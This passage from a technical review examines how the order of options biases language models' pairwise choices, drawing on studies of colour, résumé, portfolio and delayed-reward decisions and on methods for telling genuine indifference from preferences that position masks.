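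The two explanations predict different patterns in the scores behind the letters. A researcher could vary the sum in small steps and plot the log-odds of choosing the money, with one curve for each order. If position adds a constant, the curves will stay the same distance apart at every sum, including those where the choice is obvious. If A is a placeholder for indifference, the curves will separate near the point of indifference and come together on either side. Ten samples at temperature 1 are too few for this test, because they cannot distinguish a probability of 99% from one of 99.99%.

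In a study of investment choices, Buchanan and Foster found that position decided none of 1,260 comparisons with one clearly better option, 14% of real trade-offs, and 42% of pairs with equal fitted utility. The position term was present in the scores throughout. This is some evidence that position adds a constant term to the scores, rather than acting as a placeholder when the model is indifferent.

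The study also does not support the word "learned", since it did not examine how training changes these answers. The smallest base models in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' survey experiments also favoured A whatever the order of the options. Those models had not been trained to follow instructions, and their constant choice of A probably reflects a failure to use the options. GPT-4o is a much stronger model, and its preference for A may have a different cause, but the answers alone would look the same.

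A fixed-position choice shows only that the content difference is smaller than the position term, so it indicates near-indifference only if that term is small. With a term of 0.1, the hidden preference would amount to at most a 52.5% chance of choosing the better option at temperature 1. With a term of 2.35, which *BayesJudge* estimates for Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge of summaries, that chance could be as high as 91%.

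### Giving the model a way to say it has no preference

An evaluator could also offer indifference as an answer, so that a model doesn't have to pick either option. *Mind the Gap* (2026) does this with moral dilemmas, adding "Equal" and "Depends" as options C and D after the two possible actions. The study leaves these answers out of the rankings and reports how often they occur. But because "Equal" is always option C, a model's preference for certain letters or positions could raise or lower the share of neutral answers.

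*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the separate question of whether models express indifference consistently when they must still pick an option. The researchers had models choose on behalf of an imaginary user. In one experiment, the prompt described the user's attitude to risk and asked which of two phone cases the user would pick, vivid tangerine or muted pewter. One version also stated that the user had no consistent leaning on colour. The researchers then reversed the attitude to risk and measured how far the probability of choosing each case moved, separately for each order and labelling of the options.

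When the user had no colour preference, the user's attitude to risk still moved the probability of choosing a given colour by more than 15 percentage points in 38% to 76% of the 477 test settings, depending on which of five open models made the choice. Models that used a fixed letter to express indifference would not show this effect. The models could report correctly that the user had no preference, yet their choices varied with this irrelevant trait. When the prompt gave the user a definite preference instead, shifts that large occurred in at most 3.6% of settings.

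This counts against models having a general habit of answering with a placeholder when they are indifferent. The evidence is indirect because choosing for a user whom the prompt describes as neutral may work differently from choosing between two outcomes the model itself values equally.

### Coherent rankings in smaller models

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) gives little sign that small models are less coherent than larger ones. It repeated the utility procedure with seven newer models on four sets of outcomes. Three of the sets described numbers of people or animals saved, grouped by religion, nationality or species, and the fourth contained political policies. The smallest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, had an average held-out accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 93.4% for the far larger DeepSeek V3.2 and a mean of 94.4% for all seven. Each average combines four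 accuracies, each measured on roughly 460 to 700 held-out pairs, so a gap of less than one point could easily be chance.

Many of these comparisons were easy. Saving a thousand people of one religion is plainly better than saving one, and within each group the fitted utilities followed the numbers almost perfectly. The policies have no such numbers, and mean accuracy on them fell to 92.1%. Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek V3.2 tied for the lowest score on that set, at 88.9%. So a small recent model can look as coherent as much larger ones. This does not contradict the link between coherence and capability that Mazeika and colleagues reported, because parameter count is not the same as capability, and Zhou and Ackerman did not compare the models on a general benchmark.

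They showed each pair in both orders at temperature 0, where Mazeika and colleagues had used 1, and counted a reply with no valid choice as half a vote for each option. If a model picked the same position both times, each option got one vote, which has the same effect on the fit as two invalid replies. The paper reports how well the utilities predict choices but not how often reversing the order changed the winner. Qwen 3.5 9B may therefore have a stronger position bias than the other models and still reach nearly the same accuracy.

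Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether the utilities affected the quality of a model's work. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that the best entry would fund an outcome that the model ranked either high or low. A panel of other models, which did not see the promise, chose the work written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, excluding ties. This is not reliably different from half. Work written in response to a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. A coherent ranking in forced-choice questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will work harder for outcomes it ranks highly. Wang and colleagues connected choice and work more directly by having models carry out the tasks they picked.

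In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested the original outcomes more strictly, using a method similar to raising the sum of money in small steps. For each of 100 outcomes they prepared three weaker and three stronger versions, and a separate model checked that all seven, including the original, formed a clear order. Each tested model compared every version with the same 30 statements, ten times in each order at temperature zero. A model passed on a statement if its rate of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome became more attractive. The table shows how often three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed, with reasoning off and on.

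| GPT-5.4 version | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest model did worse than the middle one in both columns. The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere among the seven versions counts as a failure. Still, a constant position effect cannot explain the failures. Adding the same bonus to all seven versions leaves their order unchanged, so the rate can stay flat or rise but not fall. A position effect that changes with the wording could still cause a dip.

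For the same reason, the two forms of near-indifference get opposite results. A model that always answers A passes, because it chooses the outcome exactly half the time at every step and a flat line is allowed. A model that answers at random would almost never pass, because seven noisy rates rarely come out in order. Ajavi and colleagues therefore add measures of the overall trend, which help identify flat lines.

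### One ranking or several

The Thurstonian model treats inconsistent choices as noise around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* challenges that assumption. It tested seven open models on four sets of 50 items: jokes, people whom a self-driving car might hit, US cities and radioactive isotopes. The models compared every pair in both orders and under four wordings, with random letters as labels.

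The test uses strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if x beats y and y beats z, each at least half the time, then x beats z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The researchers measured the average shortfall from this condition and compared it with the shortfall that sampling noise around one ranking would produce. The observed shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every combination of model and task. The excess remained when they repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order.

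The median excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points (Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations) to 9.2 points (OLMo 3 7B on the driving dilemma). OLMo 3 7B, the smallest of the seven models, had the largest excess on all four tasks. But Qwen 3.6 35B, the largest, had nearly as large an excess on the driving dilemma, so the excess did not simply fall with size.

The control for order is weaker than it appears, because the same item of a pair always comes first within each of the eight combinations, so the position term does not cancel. Suppose that x always comes before y and z, and y before z. Suppose also that z is worth 0.7 more than y, y is worth 0.7 more than x, and first place adds 1. At temperature 1, x beats y and y beats z, each 57% of the time, because of position, but z beats x 60% of the time because of content. These preferences form a cycle, although the model has one ranking and a constant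 position term. Averaging over both orders would remove the cycle. The researchers' first test combined both orders equally, but it also combined the four wordings, and a model may rank the items differently under each.

The test also assumes that every item carries the same amount of noise, but Mazeika and colleagues let the variance differ between items. Suppose x and y each have a variance of 0.02 and z has a variance of 1. Suppose also that x's mean is 0.2 above y's, and y's is 0.2 above z's. Then x beats y 84% of the time and y beats z 58%, but x beats z only 65%. These rates violate the condition even though they all come from a single ranking.

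A cycle in the combined results is harder to reconcile with one ranking, because the Thurstonian formula always makes the outcome with the higher mean the more likely choice. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, produced such a cycle on the driving dilemma. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete more often than a male executive, and the executive more often than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

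The researchers propose that such a model has several rankings and follows one on each trial, chosen with fixed probabilities. In most cases, a mixture of up to five rankings predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the driving dilemma and the isotopes. The number of rankings is less certain, because the method was reliable only up to four on artificial data, and the estimate for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the driving dilemma was 4.89. The researchers acknowledge that noise shared between comparisons could look like a mixture.

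If the proposal is right, a choice rate near one half may come from two firm rankings that disagree. A model that followed each ranking half the time would choose x in about half of its answers in either order, as an indifferent model might. The city questions show how this could happen even when there is a correct answer. Denver is the 19th-largest city in the United States. Two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B, with a combined weight of 41%, place it third among the 50 cities, and the ranking with the most weight places it 41st. Over many trials, the model could seem undecided between Denver and a mid-sized city, although each of these rankings gives a clear answer.

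## Paint colours and résumés

When a model picks the same position in both orders, it may be indifferent, or position may be overriding a weaker preference. Yin and colleagues call the first case tie-breaking and the second distortion. Distortion is more serious because it makes the model choose an option it would otherwise rank lower, whereas tie-breaking does little harm when either option would do. To tell the two apart, the researchers asked models to choose colours for a child's room and candidates for a job, first at temperature zero and then with enough randomness for weak preferences to show.

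### Pairs of similar quality

The main tests used three small models from 2024: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. The researchers asked each model to list comparable colours in four quality tiers, called Ideal, Fair, Plain and Harsh. GPT-4o-mini's Ideal pair was aqua mist and soft sky blue, and its Harsh pair was onyx and obsidian. For the job task, GPT-4o-mini wrote résumés at four levels, from Best to Weak, for mechanical engineers, nurses, journalists and estate agents.

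The models replied with the name of the colour or candidate, not with a letter. Letters were the main source of bias in the exams that Zheng and colleagues studied, but they cannot explain the colour results, because the colours had no labels.

The researchers deliberately picked pairs in which neither option won consistently. The order of the options was therefore likely to matter, as it did for close pairs in Buchanan and Foster's investment study, so the results do not show how often order decides ordinary choices.

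### Robust and fragile preferences

Yin and colleagues sort preferences by comparing choices at temperature 0 with choices at a higher temperature. The shares below are averages over both orders.

| Category | Share of x at temperature 0 | Share of x at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust preference for x | 100% | Above 50% |
| Fragile preference for x | 50% | Above 50% |
| Indifference | 50% | 50% |

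In the earlier example with utilities of 5 and 5.1, the preference for y is fragile. Without noise, the bonus of 0.2 for first place hides it. Noise of up to 0.4 in either direction reveals it, because the noise overturns x's lead of 0.1 in 37.5% of trials but y's lead of 0.3 in only 12.5%.

The noise has to be large enough to overcome the position bonus. If first place added 0.5, the leads would be 0.4 and 0.6. The noise could overturn neither, so y's share would stay at 50%. Under the softmax rule a reversal is always possible, but a large position term makes reversals so rare that a modest sample may contain none.

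### What the colours revealed

At temperature 0, in each of the twelve combinations of model and colour tier, the model chose the option in one position at least 98% of the time, so averaging over the two orders would make it look indifferent in all twelve. At temperature 1, with 600 comparisons per pair, Yin and colleagues found a statistically significant preference for one colour in eight of the twelve. Most splits were close to even, but Claude 3 Haiku chose pale linen over oyster 64% of the time, and Llama 3 8B chose hot pink over burgundy 65% of the time. In the same test on résumés, they found a significant preference in five of twelve pairs.

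The count of eight significant pairs is somewhat high. One 54–46 split among the colours has a p-value of 0.023 and one among the résumés has 0.045, so the colour tests appear to be one-sided. Two-sided tests would leave seven significant pairs. A strict correction for running twelve tests would reduce that to three, which are very unlikely to be due to chance.

The averaged shares also understate how strong some of these preferences are. In the pale linen pair, Claude 3 Haiku chose whichever colour came second about 80% of the time. Combined with the 64% average, this implies that pale linen won roughly 34% of the time from first place and 94% from second. Averaging the log-odds of these two rates removes the effect of position and gives a content signal of about 1.0, or a 74% chance of choosing pale linen. The position term is larger, at about 1.7 toward second place, so at temperature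 zero Haiku picks the second colour in both orders. These figures are approximate because the 80% comes from only 100 comparisons.

So a model that always chooses the option in the same position can still have a considerable preference between the two options, even in pairs that researchers selected for being close. For at least a few of these pairs, always choosing the first option is not harmless tie-breaking, and answers at temperature zero alone cannot identify which ones.

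### From first to second as quality falls

The favoured position depended on how good the options were. The table shows how often the first option won at temperature 1.

| Model and task | Highest tier | Second tier | Third tier | Lowest tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, colours | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, colours | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B, colours | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
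| Claude 4 Sonnet, colours | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, résumés | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, résumés | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, résumés | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |

Every model favoured the first option in the highest tier and the second in the lowest. Yin and colleagues added Claude 4 Sonnet, a much stronger model from 2025, to check whether the pattern was limited to small models. It showed the same shift, and in the two lowest tiers it chose by position more consistently than Claude 3 Haiku did. The two models compared different colours, so the results do not show that position bias grew with capability, but they do show that greater capability did not remove it.

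The résumé results are better evidence of a link with quality than the colour results, because the résumés covered four professions. Each colour tier contained only one pair per model, so the shift could come from something particular to those colours. Weaker résumés are likely to be shorter, though, so length may contribute to the résumé results.

Yin and colleagues suggest that models might compare each option with a reference point learned in training. Options above that point would then gain from coming first, and options below it would lose. The experiments did not test this explanation.

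This shift can make position bias hard to see in an average. Llama 3 8B chose the favoured position within each résumé tier 89% of the time on average, but across all four tiers it chose the first candidate about 43% of the time, which suggests only a mild lean toward the second. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of social intelligence, 12 of 15 models chose the first of two persuaders between 45% and 58% of the time. Such figures could mean that position had little effect, or that opposite effects on different questions cancelled out.

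Yin and colleagues propose using position bias as a signal of quality, since a strong bias toward the first option would suggest that both options are good. An evaluator would have to calibrate this for each model and task, because Claude 3 Haiku already favoured the second colour in the Fair tier, where Llama 3 8B still strongly favoured the first.

### The middle of three

In a pair, the second option is also the last. To distinguish a preference for the second position from a preference for the last, Yin and colleagues offered three options in all six orders. With the weakest résumés, GPT-4o-mini had chosen the second of two candidates every time. Given three, it chose the middle one 82% of the time and the last one 15%. Claude 3 Haiku had also nearly always chosen the second of two, but given three it chose the last 74% of the time. The two models' similar choices in pairs therefore came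 from different position preferences.

GPT-4o-mini favoured the middle résumé in all three tiers below the best, choosing it up to 92% of the time. It also chose the middle colour 83% of the time in the Plain tier, and Claude 3 Haiku chose it 69% of the time in the Harsh tier. Llama 3 8B never favoured the middle. A single bonus for first place cannot describe these results, so a model of three-way choice needs a separate term for each place that can change with the quality of the options.

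Claude Instant 1.2 showed a similar preference in *Reducing Selection Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), avoiding the first and last items in a list and favouring the third. But the effect is not general, since answers in *Overwhelmed by Choice* clustered near the front.

### Newer models and a known better candidate

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 professions. The models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of them significantly favoured the first. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model, which favoured the second. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and balanced their positions, the models chose Candidate A only 52.3% of the time, so position evidently mattered more than the label.

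Rozado's CVs were closely matched, so his results could still reflect tie-breaking. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested pairs with a known quality gap. They started from résumés that met all of a job's requirements, then removed required qualifications or added preferred ones. Human experts agreed with the intended ranking in about 80% of their judgements.

All four open models in the study chose the stronger résumé significantly more often when it came second. At temperature zero, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose it less than half the time when it came first. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker résumé was more likely to win in that order. But the prompt allowed ties, so the models may have declared a tie in some of the cases where they didn't choose the stronger résumé.

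When these two models scored résumés one at a time, both gave lower average scores in all 14 jobs after the researchers removed three required qualifications. An inability to detect the missing qualifications therefore cannot fully explain the order effect in pairs. This is the best evidence here for distortion, because it does not depend on inferring a hidden preference from a few percentage points.

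Rozado's models mostly favoured the first candidate, while Roy and colleagues' models favoured the second. The studies used different models, but résumé quality may also contribute to the difference. Rozado used CVs that strong models had written to look professional, while many of Roy and colleagues' résumés met only the minimum requirements or fell short of them. If the quality shift holds for these models, it would push the two studies' results in opposite directions, but nobody has tested this directly.

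Some stronger models show less position bias. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026), models compared translations in both orders. On Chinese, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a disagreement score of 12.6 between the orders, compared with 51.4 for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. But position bias can also vary with the prompt format, even within a single recent model. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), the position term for Gemma 4 was 0.17 under one format and 0.88 under another. If two options were equally attractive, these values would give the first a 54% or 71% chance of being chosen.

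### Telling a tie from a small preference

No number of samples can prove that a model is exactly indifferent. With 600 comparisons and no position bias, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so an observed 50% is compatible with a true rate from 46% to 54%. If the true rate were 55%, a two-sided test would detect the preference about 69% of the time. If it were 52%, the test would detect the preference only 17% of the time, and raising that to 80% would take about 4,900 comparisons.

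The category therefore depends on how long the researcher keeps sampling. A 56–44 split is significant after 600 comparisons but not after 100, so the same pair could count as indifferent in one study and fragile in another. With enough samples, nearly every pair would count as fragile, because two options are unlikely to have exactly equal scores. Estimating the preference with a margin of error is more informative than assigning a category. A researcher can also decide in advance what size of preference is too small to matter, then test whether the whole margin of error falls below that limit.

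The usual test treats every answer as a coin flip, but strong position bias makes the answers vary far less. If a model chooses the first option 98% of the time, the standard error of the averaged share after 600 comparisons is about 0.6 points, not 2. GPT-4o-mini split 53–47 on its Ideal colours, which Yin and colleagues report as not significant. If position bias was as strong in all 600 comparisons as in the first 100, that split is about four standard errors from a tie. A test that compared the two orders separately might have found a preference that the pooled test missed.

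Even temperature 1 may be too low to show whether a model is indifferent. Claude 3 Haiku split 50–50 on the two lowest résumé tiers, but in the main résumé comparisons it had chosen the second candidate at least 99% of the time in both tiers. The even split is therefore no evidence that Haiku was indifferent. A researcher would need a higher temperature or the underlying scores to find out.

Ordinary noise can also look like an effect of position when a researcher has only one answer per order. Suppose a model picks its preferred option with probability p in each order, and position plays no part. Reversing the order then changes the winner in 2p(1 − p) of cases, which is never more than half. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) applies this limit to a panel of models that judged pairs of responses. The Llama and Qwen judges had reversal rates below one half, so their reversals could reflect noise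 or mild position bias. The Gemma judge followed the first position in about 88% of its choices, according to the fitted position model.

Sampling at a higher temperature also works only if the added randomness doesn't change the model's preferences. The softmax rule guarantees this for one-token answers, and some evidence supports it for longer tasks. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B's rankings of countries at several temperatures were nearly identical to its rankings at temperature 1, with the largest differences at temperature 0. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that higher temperatures weakened GPT-3.5's strongest preferences between software tools but left the overall pattern similar.

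The preferences found by sampling may still be preferences for certain words. Since the models answered with a colour or a name, a tendency to write one name more readily would look like a preference for that candidate. Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, although each name appeared equally often with each résumé. To test for hidden preferences, Yin and colleagues used two names that had shown little of this bias, but the colour test had no equivalent control.

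Researchers can also let the model declare a tie. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), seven of nine models declared a tie on at least 94% of 1,240 résumé pairs when the prompt allowed it. When the prompt forced a choice, models overwhelmingly picked the first candidate. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports that five models declared a tie whenever two applications differed only in a detail such as race or a hobby. Tie-breaking is a good explanation for why models keep choosing the same position on pairs like these.

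A tie option can also hide small preferences, because a model may declare a tie whenever the options are close but not equal. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) checks for this with two sets of candidate pairs. Declining to choose is correct in the set where the candidates are equally qualified and an error in the set where one is clearly better.

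## Portfolios and delayed rewards

No standard scale measures how much better one résumé is than another, so a researcher who finds a position effect cannot say exactly how close the candidates were. Investments are easier to control because two numbers describe each one: its expected return and how much that return may vary. Buchanan and Foster offered choices in which one investment was better on both measures, choices in which the higher return came with higher risk, and choices between identical investments.

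### Twelve models and 170 portfolios

The researchers tested seven open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and five closed ones: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each prompt asked for a choice between two annual portfolios, labelled A and B, and ended with the words "I choose Option". The 170 portfolios had expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. The researchers presented pairs in both orders to separate the effects of content and position.

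They summarised each model's attitude to risk with a formula for the value of a portfolio:

V = μ − βR, with R = σ² + μ²,

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. A larger β means a stronger aversion to risk. A second number, κ, converts a difference in V into a difference between the letter scores, so it measures how strongly the model responds to the content of the options.

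Suppose one portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. Their R values are 125 and 544. The riskier portfolio offers 7 more points of return for 419 more units of R, so a model prefers it if β is below 7/419, or about 0.017. All twelve models had a β between 0.003 and about 0.011, so all of them should prefer the riskier portfolio. For Gemma 4 31B, the fitted formula gives log-odds of 7.6 for choosing it, or a 99.95% chance at temperature 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, the log-odds are 0.12, or a 53% chance. Llama ranks the two portfolios in the same order as Gemma, but its sampled answers would look almost random even with the effect of position removed.

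### Why the scores can serve as utilities

To prove that softmax is a random utility model, Buchanan and Foster give each option i a total of u(i) + t·ε(i), where u(i) is its score, t is the temperature and each ε is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution. The option with the highest total wins. The chance that a Gumbel draw falls below z is exp(−exp(−z)). The proof has three steps:

1. Hold ε(i) fixed. Option i beats option j if ε(j) is below ε(i) + (u(i) − u(j))/t.
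2. The draws are independent, so the chance that i beats every other option is the product of the separate Gumbel probabilities.
3. Averaging that product over all values of ε(i) gives 1 ÷ the sum of exp((u(j) − u(i))/t) over all tokens j. Multiplying top and bottom by exp(u(i)/t) gives the softmax formula.

A researcher with an open model can read the values directly, because they are the letter scores, whereas an economist who studies people must infer the values from their choices. The temperature affects only the noise.

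However, the proof applies to any network that uses softmax, including one that always answers A or one with random weights. It shows only that the scores behave like utilities for the letters. The researchers used other tests, such as swapping the options, to investigate whether the scores also reflect a stable preference between portfolios.

For closed models, they had to infer the scores from repeated answers. They sent each of 400 pairs 20 times in each order at temperature 1 and counted the replies. They then searched for the values of κ, β and an average bonus for the first option that made the counts most probable. This works best for close pairs. If the log-odds of A are 5, the model answers A 99.3% of the time, and all 20 replies will be A in 87% of cases. Log-odds of 10 would usually produce the same 20 replies.

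### The same portfolio twice

Reflexivity is the principle that an option is exactly as good as itself. Here, it means that a model should give the letters A and B equal scores when both stand for the same portfolio. Buchanan and Foster measure reflexivity with the index 2 ÷ (1 + exp(gap/t)), where gap is the absolute difference between the two scores and t is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the index is 1 for a gap of 0, 0.54 for a gap of 1 and 0.01 for a gap of 5.

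When the options were identical, nine of the twelve models averaged below 0.1, meaning that on average they put more than 95% of their valid answers on one letter. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.000. Only Llama 3.1 8B (0.84) and Gemma 2 9B (0.80), two of the weaker models and both small and older, came close to an even split. The stronger models tended to stick to one position.

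The index is higher for models whose scores are all close together, and a model that answered at random would get a perfect 1, so this result does not mean that the weaker models were more rational. Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest κ of the twelve models, so it distinguished least between different portfolios as well as between identical ones.

Changing the wording of the prompt could also turn one pattern into the other. Ministral 3 8B rose from 0.09 to 0.72 when a compact list replaced the full sentences. When the researchers kept the sentences but changed a few words, such as "Option" to "Portfolio", Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.80 to 0.17.

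The gaps on identical portfolios were often much larger than the usual effect of position. Qwen 3 14B's index of 0.0009 implies an average gap of at least 7.7. On pairs that traded return against risk, listing a portfolio first raised the model's log-odds of choosing it by only 1.4 on average. If position had a constant effect, the two averages would be equal.

This gives some support to Mazeika and colleagues' proposal that a model falls back on a default letter when it has no preference. But the strong default may be limited to identical options. On pairs with different numbers but equal fitted utility, Qwen 3 14B chose by position only 39% of the time. That share should have been much higher if the first position had still added 7.7.

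### When position decides the choice

Buchanan and Foster measured how often position changed a decision by calculating the share of pairs in which an open model picked the same letter in both orders, which they call the position-determined rate. They compared three types of pair, with 1,260 comparisons of each type across the seven models. The last column gives the average size of the content signal, ignoring its direction.

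| Type of pair | Decided by position | Content signal (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| One option has a higher return and lower risk | 0% | 6.1 |
| One option has a higher return and higher risk | 14.0% | 4.2 |
| Both options have equal fitted utility | 42.0% | 1.8 |

When one option was clearly better, the position term remained in the scores but was too small to change which letter scored highest. It outweighed the content difference more often when the options were closer.

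Even pairs with equal fitted utility were not exact ties. A content signal of 1.8 corresponds to an 86% chance of choosing the favoured option with the effect of position removed. The formula only approximates each model's scores, and the researchers used the same pairs for every model even though β varied nearly fourfold. With exact ties, the position-determined rate would probably exceed 42%.

In 14% of the real trade-offs in Buchanan and Foster's appendix, reversing the list of portfolios would have led the model to pick one with a different return and risk. This contradicts their main discussion, where they say that models show position bias only when the portfolios are identical, so it has no economic consequence.

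### Differences between models

The table compares the seven open models. A positive position term favours the first option.

| Model | κ | Average position term | Decided by position: trade-offs | Decided by position: equal utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.17 | 14.4% | 37.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.16 | 0.59 | 15.0% | 58.9% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.10 | 0.38 | 9.4% | 43.3% |
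| Gemma 2 9B | 0.25 | 0.72 | 18.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.48 | −0.57 | 4.4% | 35.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 20.0% | 52.8% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.63 | 1.38 | 16.1% | 38.9% |

The study reports no benchmark scores for these models, so size and generation are the only guides to capability. Neither was consistently related to how often a model chose by position. On pairs with equal utility, the larger Llama model chose by position much more often than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen model did so less often than the smaller one. Gemma 4 chose by position far less often than any other model on trade-offs, but more often than the older and smaller Gemma 2 on equal-utility pairs.

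κ shows a clearer difference. It was about four times as high in the larger Llama model as in the smaller one, twice as high in the larger Qwen model, and six times as high in Gemma 4 as in Gemma 2. So among these open models, the weaker member of each family had flatter scores, and its sampled choices would be closer to even. The closed models do not follow this pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a higher κ than Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 0.39 compared with 0.28.

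Dividing the position term by κ gives the extra return that would affect a choice as much as being in the first position, with R held constant. This was about 4.5 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.6 for the 70B version. Content and position both had more influence in the larger model, which may explain why the two models' rates on trade-offs were nearly equal. Gemma 4 favored the second position, but only by the equivalent of 0.4 points.

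Qwen 3 8B is an exception. Listing an option first added only one point on average, yet this model had the highest rate on trade-offs. Its position term averaged 0.30 on the main set of pairs and about −1.0 on random sets from the same range of portfolios, so strong effects in opposite directions may have partly cancelled out in the average.

A model's rate of fixed-position choice thus depends on the test items as well as on the model. Suppose that being listed first always adds 1 to an option's log-odds. Position then determines the choice in 10% of pairs if the content differences are spread evenly between −10 and 10, but in half of pairs if they are spread evenly between −2 and 2. Yin and colleagues deliberately picked close pairs of colours and résumés, so their results cannot be compared directly with those from a broader test. Giving every model the same items does not fully solve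 this problem, because a pair that is close for one model may not be close for another.

### Reasoning and fine-tuning

When Buchanan and Foster asked four small open models to explain their reasoning before answering, the position term grew in magnitude in all four. It rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B and changed from 0.30 to −1.14 in Qwen 3 8B. κ also rose, but the position term grew faster, so for Llama the value of first place rose from 4.5 to about 14 points of return.

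These figures need some caution, because a model that reasons in writing has often settled on its answer before it gives the final letter. A larger position term after written reasoning may partly reflect the model's greater certainty in its answer, whatever first pushed it toward that option.

Training had the opposite effect. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B so that its score gaps matched a chosen level of risk aversion. They penalized it for treating identical portfolios differently and for changing its preference when the options swapped places. On new pairs, its reflexivity index rose from 0.84 to 0.99 at both target levels. Earlier training without these penalties had produced an index of only 0.61 for the nearly risk-neutral target. So developers can remove most position bias from a narrow task by training against it directly, but the experiment did not test whether the improvement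 carries over to other kinds of choice.

### Delayed rewards and deadlines

In the portfolio study, a pair had a correct answer only if one option was better on both counts. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave thirty models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. The prompt either stated a time horizon, from one month to 50 years, or left it out. With a horizon of one, two or five years, only the smaller sum would arrive in time, so the horizon determined the answer.

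For each of these ten conditions, every model answered 48 pairs of prompts, and the two prompts in a pair differed only in the order of the options. Order stability is the share of pairs in which a model chose the same sum both times.

| Time horizon | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 92% | 98% | 92% | 92% |
| 6 months | 100% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
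| 1 year | 6% | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 years | 0% | 65% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 years | 6% | 83% | 100% | 94% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 98% | 73% |

The first two columns show separate versions of a small open model from Alibaba. At horizons of one, two and five years, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 nearly always picked whichever option came first. Averaged over both orders, it chose the larger sum 47% to 53% of the time, which would look like indifference. Order made no difference at six months and ten years, where the horizon matched the date of one payment.

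An option's position can therefore outweigh its content even when one answer is clearly right, because a difference that is obvious to a person may have only a small effect on the model's scores. The size of the larger sum had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 at these horizons, so its choices do not seem to reflect a trade-off between the extra money and the deadline.

Qwen3-4B's order stability rose as the horizon lengthened from one to five years, but the model also chose the wrong answer more often. At five years, it chose the ten-year payment 92% of the time, so order stability can be high because a model consistently makes the same mistake.

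At horizons of one to five years, the results fit the expectation that more capable models do better. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 chose the smaller, earlier payment at least 95% of the time, while most open models with about 4 billion parameters or fewer did so less than half the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the Claude models' success to a simple rule of taking the earlier payment for any horizon under ten years. That may be right, but correct reasoning about the deadline would produce the same answers.

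Without a stated horizon, the order of the options affected some of the strong models more than the weak one. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the larger sum 100% of the time when it came second and 23% when it came first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 94% and 17% of the time. Both models mostly picked the second option, which makes their averages of 62% and 55% look like a mild preference for waiting. The weak model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, chose the larger sum at least 92% of the time in either order.

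In a separate experiment, the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to choose between a small sum today and a larger one later. They raised the later sum until the answer changed, up to 20 times the immediate amount. They found a switching point for 26 of 27 questions when the model answered directly, but for only 10 when it reasoned first, because it then often kept choosing the immediate sum. In one case it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. Swapping the order of the options would not detect this problem, because a model that always takes the money today gives the same answer in either order. Detecting that the model ignores the amounts requires varying them.

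### Taking away the evidence

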